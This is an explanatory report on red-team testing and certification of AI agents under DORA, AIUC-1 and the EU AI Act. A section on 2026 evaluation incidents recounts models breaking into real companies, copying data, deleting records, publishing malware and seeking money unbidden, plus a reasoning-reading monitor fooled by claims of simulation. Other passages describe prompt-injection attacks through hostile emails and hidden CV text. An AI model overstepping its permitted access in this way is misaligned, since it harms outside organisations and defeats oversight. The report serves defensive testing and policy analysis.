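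DORA's staffing rules allow a rough estimate of what a test costs. They require an external attack team to have a manager and at least two other testers. If all three worked full time for 12 weeks, they would spend 180 person-days on the test. At an assumed €1,500 per person per day, that would cost €270,000, excluding the threat research, the bank's own staff and the repairs.

A test every three years can be very realistic, but it is not continuous. After a 12-week attack ends, about two years and nine months pass before the next one begins. A bank that followed Anthropic's Opus releases would have replaced its agent's model several times between February and July 2026 alone. DORA also requires other, more frequent security testing, but the operator has to decide whether that testing includes new attacks on the agent.

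### AI tests that reached real companies

The banks' rules are written for human testers who know the limits of a test. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outsiders' systems during tests. Most of these were tests of a model's capabilities, not attacks on a product in use. In such a test, the developer asks the model to break into a simulated network, usually with the safeguards against misuse switched off, to find out how dangerous the model could be.

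On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic later found a seventh, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search that began with 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

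All seven runs used exercises from the same outside partner, Irregular. Claude had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. According to Anthropic, the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

| Model | What happened | How the model treated its target |
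|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Continued after it had been unable to abort the task |
| Opus 4.7, four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing its surroundings as a simulation |
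| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including at least one such case. But the rate varied widely between exercises. Four of the six runs came from the exercise in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one, so repeating that exercise would have revealed the problem much sooner than adding new exercises at random.

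The affected organisations were no quicker to notice the intrusions. When Anthropic published its first account, it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion. The January incident became known only in August.

Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in August 2026 in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google also confirmed that its model had entered real companies' systems, and The Indian Express put the number at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

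Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not by mistake. The model then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of Claude's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it kept repeating this in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic revised that view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

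Anthropic had also restarted the models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. When the signs of a real environment became clearer, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the repeats, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

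Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, because they interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and recklessness, because they pursued the task even when it could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal their actions and no goals beyond the assigned task. The open network and the models' poor judgement are both plausible causes, since a sealed network would have prevented all of the incidents and a model with better judgement would have stopped even without one. Anthropic has commissioned the evaluation organisation METR to investigate independently, with access to the company's records and staff.

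Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it later simulated such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was correct in this exercise, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% figure to real situations.

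### Official responses

The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers called for full enforcement of the EU's AI rules, including fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check companies' claims itself, because the most demanding duties currently rely on what providers declare. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

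The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers doubt the AI Act applies to such tests. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system enters the market. Anthropic ran these exercises as part of its checks before release, which supports the lawyers' reading. But the same paragraph excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a simulated environment. Although the attacks reached real companies, the exercises were meant to be simulations, so they fit that definition poorly. An operator who attacks an agent already in use has a weaker claim to the exemption, because the agent has already been released.

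The Australian government responded with cybersecurity guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026. It recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, limit the agent's permissions, give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on the model's built-in safeguards. The guidance does not cover the security of production systems.

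### What a test on a live agent needs

A test attack on the live refund agent carries both dangers. It could disrupt the shop's business, as a bank's testers could disrupt the bank's. The agent can also act on the outside world, as Claude could in the exercises, so if a hostile email tricks it, it sends real money.

The shop can isolate the test by creating fictional customers with their own orders and with payment cards that the shop controls. The agent handles the hostile emails with temporary credentials that give access only to these customers, so a successful attack moves money between the shop's own accounts. The shop has to verify this separation before each test, for example by checking that the credentials can't open a real customer's record. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify network isolation before every evaluation, after relying on a configuration that turned out to be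 wrong.

Isolating an agent can make the test less realistic. An agent with fewer permissions has a different configuration from the one customers use, and obviously invented customer names may help the model recognise the test. The shop can reduce both problems by copying the normal permissions exactly and limiting only the accounts they apply to.

The shop should limit tests on the live system to actions it can undo or redirect. The payment system can hold test refunds for a day before releasing them, and the shop can restore deleted orders from a backup it has already tested. The shop can't recall an email that has reached a stranger, so during the test it should redirect all outgoing mail to addresses it owns. It should test any other action in an exact copy of the system, separate from the real one. After the test, the shop also has to delete the hostile emails, or the agent may read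 them again while working for a real customer.

If each successful email costs €100, a campaign of 300 emails could cost €30,000, but a spending limit of €500 would stop it after five payouts. The limit has to be in the payment system, where the agent can't change it, and should also cover purchases and computing costs. Mythos 5 tried to obtain money during its run to pay for something it needed, although nobody had given it a budget.

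Stopping early makes the measured attack success rate slightly too high on average, because the campaign always ends with a success. If the fifth payout comes on the 60th email, the simple rate is 5/60, or 8.3%. The usual correction for independent attempts leaves out the last email and its success, which gives 4/59, or 6.8%. The shop should report that it stopped at the limit, so that readers don't assume it sent all 300 planned emails.

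Before the test, the shop should set stop rules that end it if, for example, the agent pays an account outside the test list or accesses a real customer's data. A program separate from the agent has to enforce these rules, because a person who reads the records the next morning may be too late. Fifteen systems ran the software that Mythos 5 published, though it was online for only about an hour.

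The program should judge what the agent does rather than rely on its explanation. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the recorded incidents, its live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the reasoning that everything was simulated.

The agent also needs a permitted way to give up. Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that each exercise is solvable, since a model that can't reach its target may look for another one. It also wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access can turn out to be false. Such instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but the results for Mythos 5 are a good reason to add a technical barrier too.

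The shop should tell its payment company about the test in advance, or the company may treat the refunds as fraud and block the account. The test can still work if, as in the banks, a few people know about it but the staff who normally watch for fraud do not. Someone who knows can step in before those staff call the police.

If the test reaches a real customer or another company, the shop has to tell them quickly, with enough detail to limit the damage. It can't wait for them to complain, since the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and began contacting the affected organisations the following Monday, but had still not reached one of them by Thursday. Drawing up a contact list before the test can avoid part of that delay.

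## AIUC-1: a yearly certificate with quarterly attacks

Any company with an AI agent can buy AIUC-1, a certificate that comes with regular attack tests, whereas DORA's tests are compulsory for only the largest financial companies. The standard behind the certificate was written by a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to sell insurance, audits and certification for agents. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the agent has to face new tests at least every three months.

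### What the standard covers

The release of 15 July 2026, which accompanied AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, has 51 requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---:|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keeping one customer's address out of another customer's reply |
| Security | 10 | Resisting hostile emails |
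| Safety | 12 | Avoiding offensive replies and medical advice |
| Reliability | 4 | Not inventing a returns policy or paying refunds beyond its authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Naming the person who approves a new model |
| Society | 2 | Refusing to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement comes with controls, the measures a company takes to meet it. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear counts 130 controls, half mandatory and half optional. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

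AIUC lists ongoing monitoring of an agent's outputs across risk categories as optional, along with a way for users to stop or redirect the agent. The refund shop could therefore hold the certificate without watching for bad replies between quarterly tests, although a separate requirement means it must track the agent's tool calls.

AIUC updates the standard quarterly, so two agents certified in the same year may have met different requirements. In early 2026, for example, it merged two accountability requirements into others. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the customer service software company Intercom, advises buyers to check which version an agent was certified under.

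### From scope to certificate

The company first chooses which agent to submit. According to the audit firm Schellman, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, such as those that decide most independently or handle the most sensitive data. The requirements depend on what the agent can do, so a voice agent faces tests that a text agent doesn't.

Suppose the refund shop rents its agent from a software supplier whose product has the certificate. AIUC may have tested that product with a €100 refund limit and a mail filter. If the shop raises the limit to €500 and removes the filter, it is using a configuration that nobody has tested. AIUC itself told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has configured a particular agent properly.

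Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first helps the company find gaps in its safeguards and documents, and the company closes them. AIUC then attacks the production system, and the company fixes the weaknesses this reveals. An accredited auditor checks the controls. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says this includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs. AIUC says it issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's material, though Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to grant it.

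Getting certified can take little effort. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property platform, built its agent on ElevenLabs' software and got the certificate in four weeks. Its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. ElevenLabs says companies using its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met.

### One requirement, from text to evidence

Requirement B001, "Third-party testing of adversarial robustness", calls for a programme that tests whether the agent withstands hostile inputs and prompt injection. It has four main controls:

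1. The company draws up a list of the kinds of attack it has to expect. The standard suggests NIST's classification of 2023, although AIUC's submission to the FSB also cites the 2025 edition.
2. Comprehensive tests take place at least quarterly. Examples include prompt injection, jailbreaks and simulated malicious tool calls.
3. The company records the test cases, methods and outcomes, and restricts access to these records.
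4. Each finding gets an owner and a repair deadline that depends on its severity, and the company tracks the repair.

For the refund agent, the evidence might be a list of attacks (including forged sender addresses), the results of sending it 500 hostile emails, and a ticket showing that an engineer fixed the white-text vulnerability within two weeks.

The shop could produce all of this whether 1% or 30% of the attacks had succeeded. B001 sets no maximum attack success rate, no minimum number of attempts and no budget for the attacker. Limebear writes that companies receive the certificate "upon passing", so someone must apply a pass mark, but B001 doesn't contain one. AIUC is stricter in its advice to the FSB, suggesting that evidence for high-risk uses should include acceptance criteria.

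B001 also doesn't require testers to adapt their attacks to the agent's defences. According to Schellman, certification involves thousands of scenarios derived from real-world incidents. These scenarios are realistic but tend to involve known attacks, and CAISI's tests showed that an agent that resists known attacks can still be highly vulnerable to new ones. Buyers can learn whether AIUC's testers adapt their attacks only from the test report.

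AIUC's submission also gives an example similar to the refund shop's problem, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company shows how it restricts the agent's tools, limits transactions and records tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, so a certified agent may be able to pay refunds without it.

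The software vendor Aguardic reports that UiPath, which sells automation software, put its products through more than 2,000 scenarios. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If none of 417 independent tests in a category had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate for similar attacks would be about 0.7%. But Limebear doesn't give the number of failures, so readers can't tell whether that limit applies.

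### When a retest fails or the model changes

Fin's guide says the certificate stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months. The guide doesn't say that the agent has to pass them.

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed when the shop gets its certificate and 15% succeed at the next retest. Under B001, the shop assigns someone to fix the problem and sets a deadline. None of the 51 requirements covers whether AIUC suspends the certificate during the repair, or what happens if the shop misses its deadline. AIUC publishes its re-certification rules separately, and a buyer should ask how they apply here. If a failed retest doesn't affect the certificate, the shop can keep displaying its badge until the problem is fixed.

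Two other requirements cover a change of model. Under E004, the company must define which changes need approval and name an approver for each. Its examples include choosing a new model, materially changing the agent's main instructions, adding or removing safeguards, and changes that raise or lower test performance by 10%. C002 then requires internal testing, a risk assessment and a sign-off before the new version goes live.

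The company therefore tests and approves its own changes. These two requirements don't oblige AIUC to attack the new version before customers use it, so the first outside test may come up to three months later. A company that replaces its model every quarter could spend much of the year running versions that AIUC hasn't tested.

The 10% threshold is also loose if the shop measures overall accuracy. If the refund agent's accuracy falls from 98% to 95%, that is a drop of only about 3%, but the agent makes two and a half times as many mistakes. The shop would do better to set the threshold on the error rate.

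Changes that the company doesn't know about are harder to cover. Anthropic's misrouting of requests in 2025 involved no decision by its customers, so their approval processes would not have caught it. The standard requires checks on model providers, but these concern data handling, security and legal compliance, and the requirement's text doesn't mention notice of model changes.

AIUC recommended a broader approach in its advice to the FSB. It listed changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including new model versions, tools, permissions and transaction limits, as well as changes in the threats the agent faces. It usually prefers to reassess only what the change affects. If the refund limit rises to €500, for example, someone would repeat the payment tests but could skip the tests for offensive language. Such a change would be a sensible retest trigger for AIUC-1 too, provided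 an outsider ran the payment tests.

### What buyers can see

A certified company receives a certificate, a badge for its website and an audit report with the evaluation results. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, also lets certified companies display an AIUC-1 mark in its public register. The badge and mark show only that the company is certified. A buyer who wants the test results has to ask the company for the report, and Fin's guide advises buyers to do so.

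Even the report can be out of date. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, recommends also asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit (*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*). A large bank can require this evidence in its contract. The refund shop's customers are unlikely to see any results, although their addresses and payments are at risk.

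### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

AIUC-1 is marketed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines how a service company protects its systems and its customers' data, under rules set by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, which is six to twelve months according to the software company Fini.

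Suppose the shop has a rule that a manager must approve every change to the refund limit. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the rule exists and is suitable as of 1 March. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might sample the changes made between March and August and check that a manager approved each one. Neither report would show whether a hostile email can trick the agent into paying.

A Type 2 report can still reveal a temporary change that a quarterly attack would miss. If an employee raised the limit without permission in April and restored it in May, an attack in June would find nothing unusual, but the auditor might find the change in the records.

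ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. A certifier might check that the shop has assessed the risks of its refund agent, assigned someone to manage them and reviewed whether the measures work. But a well-run organisation can still have a vulnerable agent, and buyers can't learn from the certificate how often attacks on the agent succeed.

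| | What the examiner assesses | Time covered | Attacks on the agent | Who oversees the examiners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A chosen agent and its controls | 12 months, with tests at least quarterly | Yes | AIUC |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | A service company's controls | One date | No | AICPA |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | A service company's controls | Usually 6 to 12 months | No | AICPA |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management | Three years, with annual surveillance | No | Accreditation bodies |

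Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 also work under published rules about their decisions. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation board, NABCB, makes a certifier responsible for granting, refusing, suspending and restoring certificates. It also requires an enforceable contract with each client. These rules don't guarantee that a certifier will suspend a certificate.

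### Adoption and the accountants' partnership

Several well-known companies have adopted AIUC-1. Besides ElevenLabs and UiPath, they include KPMG, which describes itself as the first of the Big Four accounting firms with a certified AI capability. Intercom promotes the standard to buyers of customer service agents. In November 2026, the accounting software company BlackLine announced that it was the first certified agent-based platform for financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

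These announcements show that companies see commercial value in the certificate. They don't show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than others.

On 18 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The combination makes sense because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls and AIUC-1 adds attacks on the agent. Ten days later, the AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria, as listed on AICPA & CIMA's *Audit & Assurance* page.

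The partnership gives AIUC-1 the backing of an established profession. The joint review's independence will depend on who runs the attacks, who can refuse the certificate, and whether AIUC still accredits the auditors.

### Who defines, who tests and who profits

Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone has tested controls specific to agents, but has three objections to how the scheme works.

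The vendor has too much freedom over what the certificate covers. Zeltser writes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which tools and data belong to it. A vendor with a harmless agent that answers questions and a risky one that pays refunds could certify only the first and put the badge on the company website. AIUC proposed a definition of an agent to the FSB in July 2026. Adding it to the standard would help slightly, but the vendor could still choose which agent to submit. A certificate that names the agent, its model version and its tools would help buyers more.

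The vendor also picks the auditor, and audit firms want repeat business, so they have a reason to be quick and agreeable. SOC 2 already has this problem, and the Journal of Accountancy reports accountants' warnings that "fast and easy" promises threaten the credibility of such reports. In AIUC-1, the auditor reviews the documents and controls while AIUC runs the attacks, so a lenient auditor can't improve the attack results. But some requirements depend mostly on documents, such as the two in the society domain, under which the company must "implement or document" safeguards against misuse.

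Zeltser's most serious objection concerns AIUC itself, which writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. AIUC earns more if more companies pass. Zeltser cites the security commentator Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, describes the standard as modelled on SOC 2 and Moody's credit ratings.

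AIUC's position also creates a technical risk. If one company tests every certified agent with similar attacks, an attack it misses can work against all of them. AIUC gave the FSB a general warning about this, writing that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". It also disclosed its commercial interest and stressed that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement.

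Outsiders have some influence on the standard. KPMG mentions a consortium of more than 250 security leaders, many of whom presumably buy agents and so have reason to want strict tests. But ElevenLabs, which holds a certificate, also helps write the requirements for voice agents.

### Do insurance losses discipline the certifier?

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. A rating agency before 2008, by contrast, could give a bad bond a good grade without having to pay when the bond failed.

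This argument depends on what share of the claims AIUC pays. According to TBPN Digest, AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs covers data leaks and financial losses caused by hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and traditional insurers back it. Suppose AIUC would earn €50,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent, and the expected claims are €200,000. If AIUC pays all the claims, it expects to lose €150,000 and should refuse the agent. If it pays 10% and other insurers pay the rest, it expects to gain €30,000. In this example, AIUC has a financial reason to refuse only if it pays more than a quarter of the claims.

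The partner insurers may supply the missing pressure for rigorous testing, since they can demand stricter tests or withdraw if claims are high. But they can also protect themselves by raising premiums, capping payouts or excluding certain kinds of damage, none of which makes an agent safer. They lose no money when a certified agent without insurance fails. They would also not hear about many small losses, because a shop that loses €100 to a fraudulent refund is unlikely to file a claim.

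Claims data could test the founders' argument. AIUC would need to publish how many certified agents it insures and for how long, how many claims they produce, how much it pays, how much of that its partners cover, and which claims it rejects. Researchers would also need figures for similar agents without a certificate. The comparison would have to allow for differences between the companies, since careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

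If 4% of uncertified agents and 2% of certified ones produced a claim each year, researchers would need about 1,140 insured years in each group to detect the difference, using the earlier formula with the same 80% power and 5% significance level. With 100 agents in each group, collecting that much data would take more than 11 years.

AIUC could publish other figures sooner, such as how many applicants it has refused, how many agents have failed a retest and how many certificates it has suspended. It could also report whether companies pay higher premiums when their agents test poorly. If AIUC's insurance partners ignore the test results when they set prices, they probably don't believe that the tests predict losses.

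## The EU AI Act: when a changed system must be assessed again

Under AIUC-1, a company approves its own changes between quarterly tests. The EU AI Act is stricter, but only with systems it classes as high-risk. The responsible company must assess these systems again after a large enough change. Some high-risk systems are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside examination under EU safety law. The others serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, in eight areas that include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Paying refunds is not on the list, so the rule probably wouldn't cover the refund shop's agent, even though it moves money.

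The EU AI Act covers agents that rank job applicants. Suppose a software vendor sells such an agent to a retail chain, which uses it to draw up shortlists from CVs. The vendor rents the underlying model from a large AI company. Under the Act, the vendor is the "provider", because it sells the finished system under its own name, and the chain is the "deployer".

### From the first assessment to the incident report

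Before the sale, the vendor must show, in a conformity assessment, that the agent meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and resistance to attacks. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires vendors of most Annex III systems, including hiring agents, to carry out this assessment themselves. In ISO/IEC's terms, the result is a first-party declaration, not a certificate. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside examiner, and only if the vendor has not fully applied official technical standards. The Commission can later extend outside examination to hiring agents, taking into account how well self-assessment works.

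A "substantial modification" after the sale requires a new conformity assessment, even if the vendor sells no more copies and one customer keeps using the changed agent. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the vendor had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

The vendor must monitor the agent whether or not anything changes. *Article 72*, in the Commission's edition, requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can judge whether the agent still meets the requirements. The data can come from customers or other sources, and the vendor has to describe its method in a monitoring plan. For the hiring agent, the plan might be to check every month how often the agent shortlists men compared with women, and how often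 recruiters overrule it.

Article 73 requires the vendor to report serious incidents to the national authorities. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the vendor normally has 15 days to report, but 10 after a death and two after a widespread or especially severe incident.

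If the agent systematically rejects applicants over 50, the vendor probably has to report it, because age discrimination can breach fundamental rights law. Smaller failures are harder to classify. According to the law firm Hunton, the Commission's draft guidance treats a significant drop in accuracy as a possible incident or malfunction. But a malfunction meets the definition of a serious incident only if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the listed harms. A test attack that succeeds on invented applicants harms nobody, so the vendor would not have to report it under Article 73.

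### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page, defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the vendor assessed the system.

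Both parts of the definition are open to interpretation. The Act doesn't specify how precisely a vendor must foresee a change. It also doesn't specify whether compliance must be "affected" for the worse, so a change that makes the agent more accurate might count too.

The most detailed discussion is in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. It compares the Act's definition of substantial modification with the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules. Under the Blue Guide, a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment and changes the type of hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. When a new assessment is necessary, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests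 on aspects the change doesn't affect. If these principles also apply under the AI Act, a new assessment of the hiring agent could be much smaller than the first.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the project support or input. They have a commercial interest in fewer reassessments, though the author, Daniel Schnurr, takes sole responsibility for the conclusions.

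### Four changes to the hiring agent

**The vendor upgrades the model.** CERRE considers a similar case, in which a new model significantly changes a hiring system's accuracy. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the vendor anticipated. For example, the vendor could have written in its original documentation that it would replace the model up to four times a year, and only with versions that passed three tests. Each new version would have to rank 2,000 past applications at least as accurately as the old one, shortlist men and women at similar rates, and resist at least 98% of 300 CVs with hidden instructions. An upgrade within these limits would be a planned change.

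Even then, the exemption in Article 43 fits the upgrade poorly, because it covers systems that "continue to learn" and an agent with a fixed model learns nothing between upgrades. The vendor can still rely on the definition, which excludes planned changes of any kind. A sentence such as "we will regularly install newer models" would be a much weaker basis, because it sets no limits that anyone could check.

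The vendor also can't decide whether to reassess its agent after a change it hasn't noticed, such as the unannounced model changes that Chauvin and colleagues found.

**Someone adds a new tool.** In CERRE's main example, a retailer extends a hiring system to internal promotions, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a tool that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE thinks these unplanned changes are likely to be a substantial modification. Adding the video tool alone would probably be one too, because it can affect accuracy and treat groups of applicants differently.

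Adding a tool that books interviews is harder to classify. It doesn't change how the agent ranks candidates, but it lets the agent send messages to strangers, so a CV containing malicious instructions can do more damage. CERRE points to draft guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, under which the test is whether an update creates new routes of attack or makes known risks more likely or more harmful. The booking tool could well be a substantial modification by that test, but the guidance doesn't apply to the AI Act's definition of the term.

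**Someone edits the instructions.** The size of an edit is a poor guide to its legal effect. Telling the agent to write shorter summaries will rarely affect compliance, but an equally short instruction to prefer applicants without employment gaps could disadvantage parents and people who have been ill.

The answer is less clear if the retailer uses a setting that the vendor provided. In one of CERRE's variants, the personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. The vendor evidently foresaw that customers would use the setting, but it may never have assessed the values the retailer chose.

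**Applicants discover a new class of attack.** Suppose a video shows applicants how to hide a sentence in a CV that makes the agent rank them first. If 1% of 500 applicants use the trick and it works 80% of the time, it puts four people on a shortlist of ten. The definition requires a change to the system, and the agent has not changed, so the attack does not trigger a new assessment, even though the agent may no longer resist attacks as well as described in its documentation.

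The vendor must still monitor the system, but hidden text leaves little trace in a shortlist, and the ordinary monthly figures might look normal. If the vendor notices the attack and adds a filter, it changes the system, and CERRE lists new or reconfigured filters among the changes that can alter a system's risks. The filter might therefore require a reassessment, even though the attack would not. A vendor can make a reassessment less likely by planning for security fixes in its first assessment.

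The vendor of a hiring agent usually decides for itself whether a change is substantial and, if it is, repeats its own assessment. National authorities can challenge the decision later, but the Act doesn't require an outside examiner to review each update first.

### When the customer makes the change

The retail chain could make a substantial modification just by having the agent analyse videos for its personnel department. It would then become the provider of the modified agent and be legally required to carry out the conformity assessment, monitor the agent and report serious incidents.

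In July 2026, the EU amended these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original vendor stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Where relevant, it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the vendor clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception is more useful to the seller of a general office assistant than to the seller of a hiring agent, which is high-risk from the start.

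Companies that supply a model or tool for a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. Breaches of either duty can now lead to fines. The Act doesn't specifically list notice of model changes, so the hiring vendor would do well to require it in this agreement.

The original vendor may never learn that a customer has changed the system. CERRE finds that the customer has no direct duty to inform the vendor, and a vendor with thousands of customers can't easily monitor what each of them does.

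A company can also become a provider without changing any code. If it uses a general-purpose assistant to build a tool that filters job applications, it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Its position is less clear if recruiters use the assistant to summarise CVs and compare skills but do the ranking themselves. An agent that can plan and use other software might start screening applicants as one step in a larger task, without anyone having decided to use it for that. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. CERRE wants further guidance on who is responsible in such a case.

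### Small changes, linked systems and trials

A vendor can judge each update carefully and still miss their combined effect. If each of ten updates lowers the rate at which the agent shortlists older applicants by 2%, the rate falls by 18% in total, though no single update looked important. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification. It warns that this would mean extra work for companies. For the hiring agent, the check would take little work if the vendor compared each new version with the one it originally assessed as well as with the previous one.

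An update can also affect systems that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, which advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. A planned update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients. But the other two systems were set up for the old scores, so they may now perform worse. Each supplier could correctly conclude that it had made no substantial modification, even though the risk to patients had changed.

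It is also unclear how the Act treats trials on real users. A vendor might send a tenth of applicants to a new version to compare it with the old one. CERRE notes that this could count as research or as use of a modified system, and in the second case the vendor might need a new conformity assessment before the trial. The Act has a regulated route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but that route is meant for systems that are not yet on the market.

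CERRE's main proposal is that the AI Office publish criteria for substantial modifications, with examples of changes that do and don't qualify. It wants criteria that engineers can use and that exclude routine updates. The examples would help with common cases such as retraining on fresh data. They would also need to cover cases where one instruction counts as a substantial modification and another of the same length doesn't, so examples from real products would be more useful than a list of technical components.

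### What applies when

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU therefore postponed them:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over general-purpose models begin |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for Annex III systems, including hiring agents |
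| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in products covered by EU safety law |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

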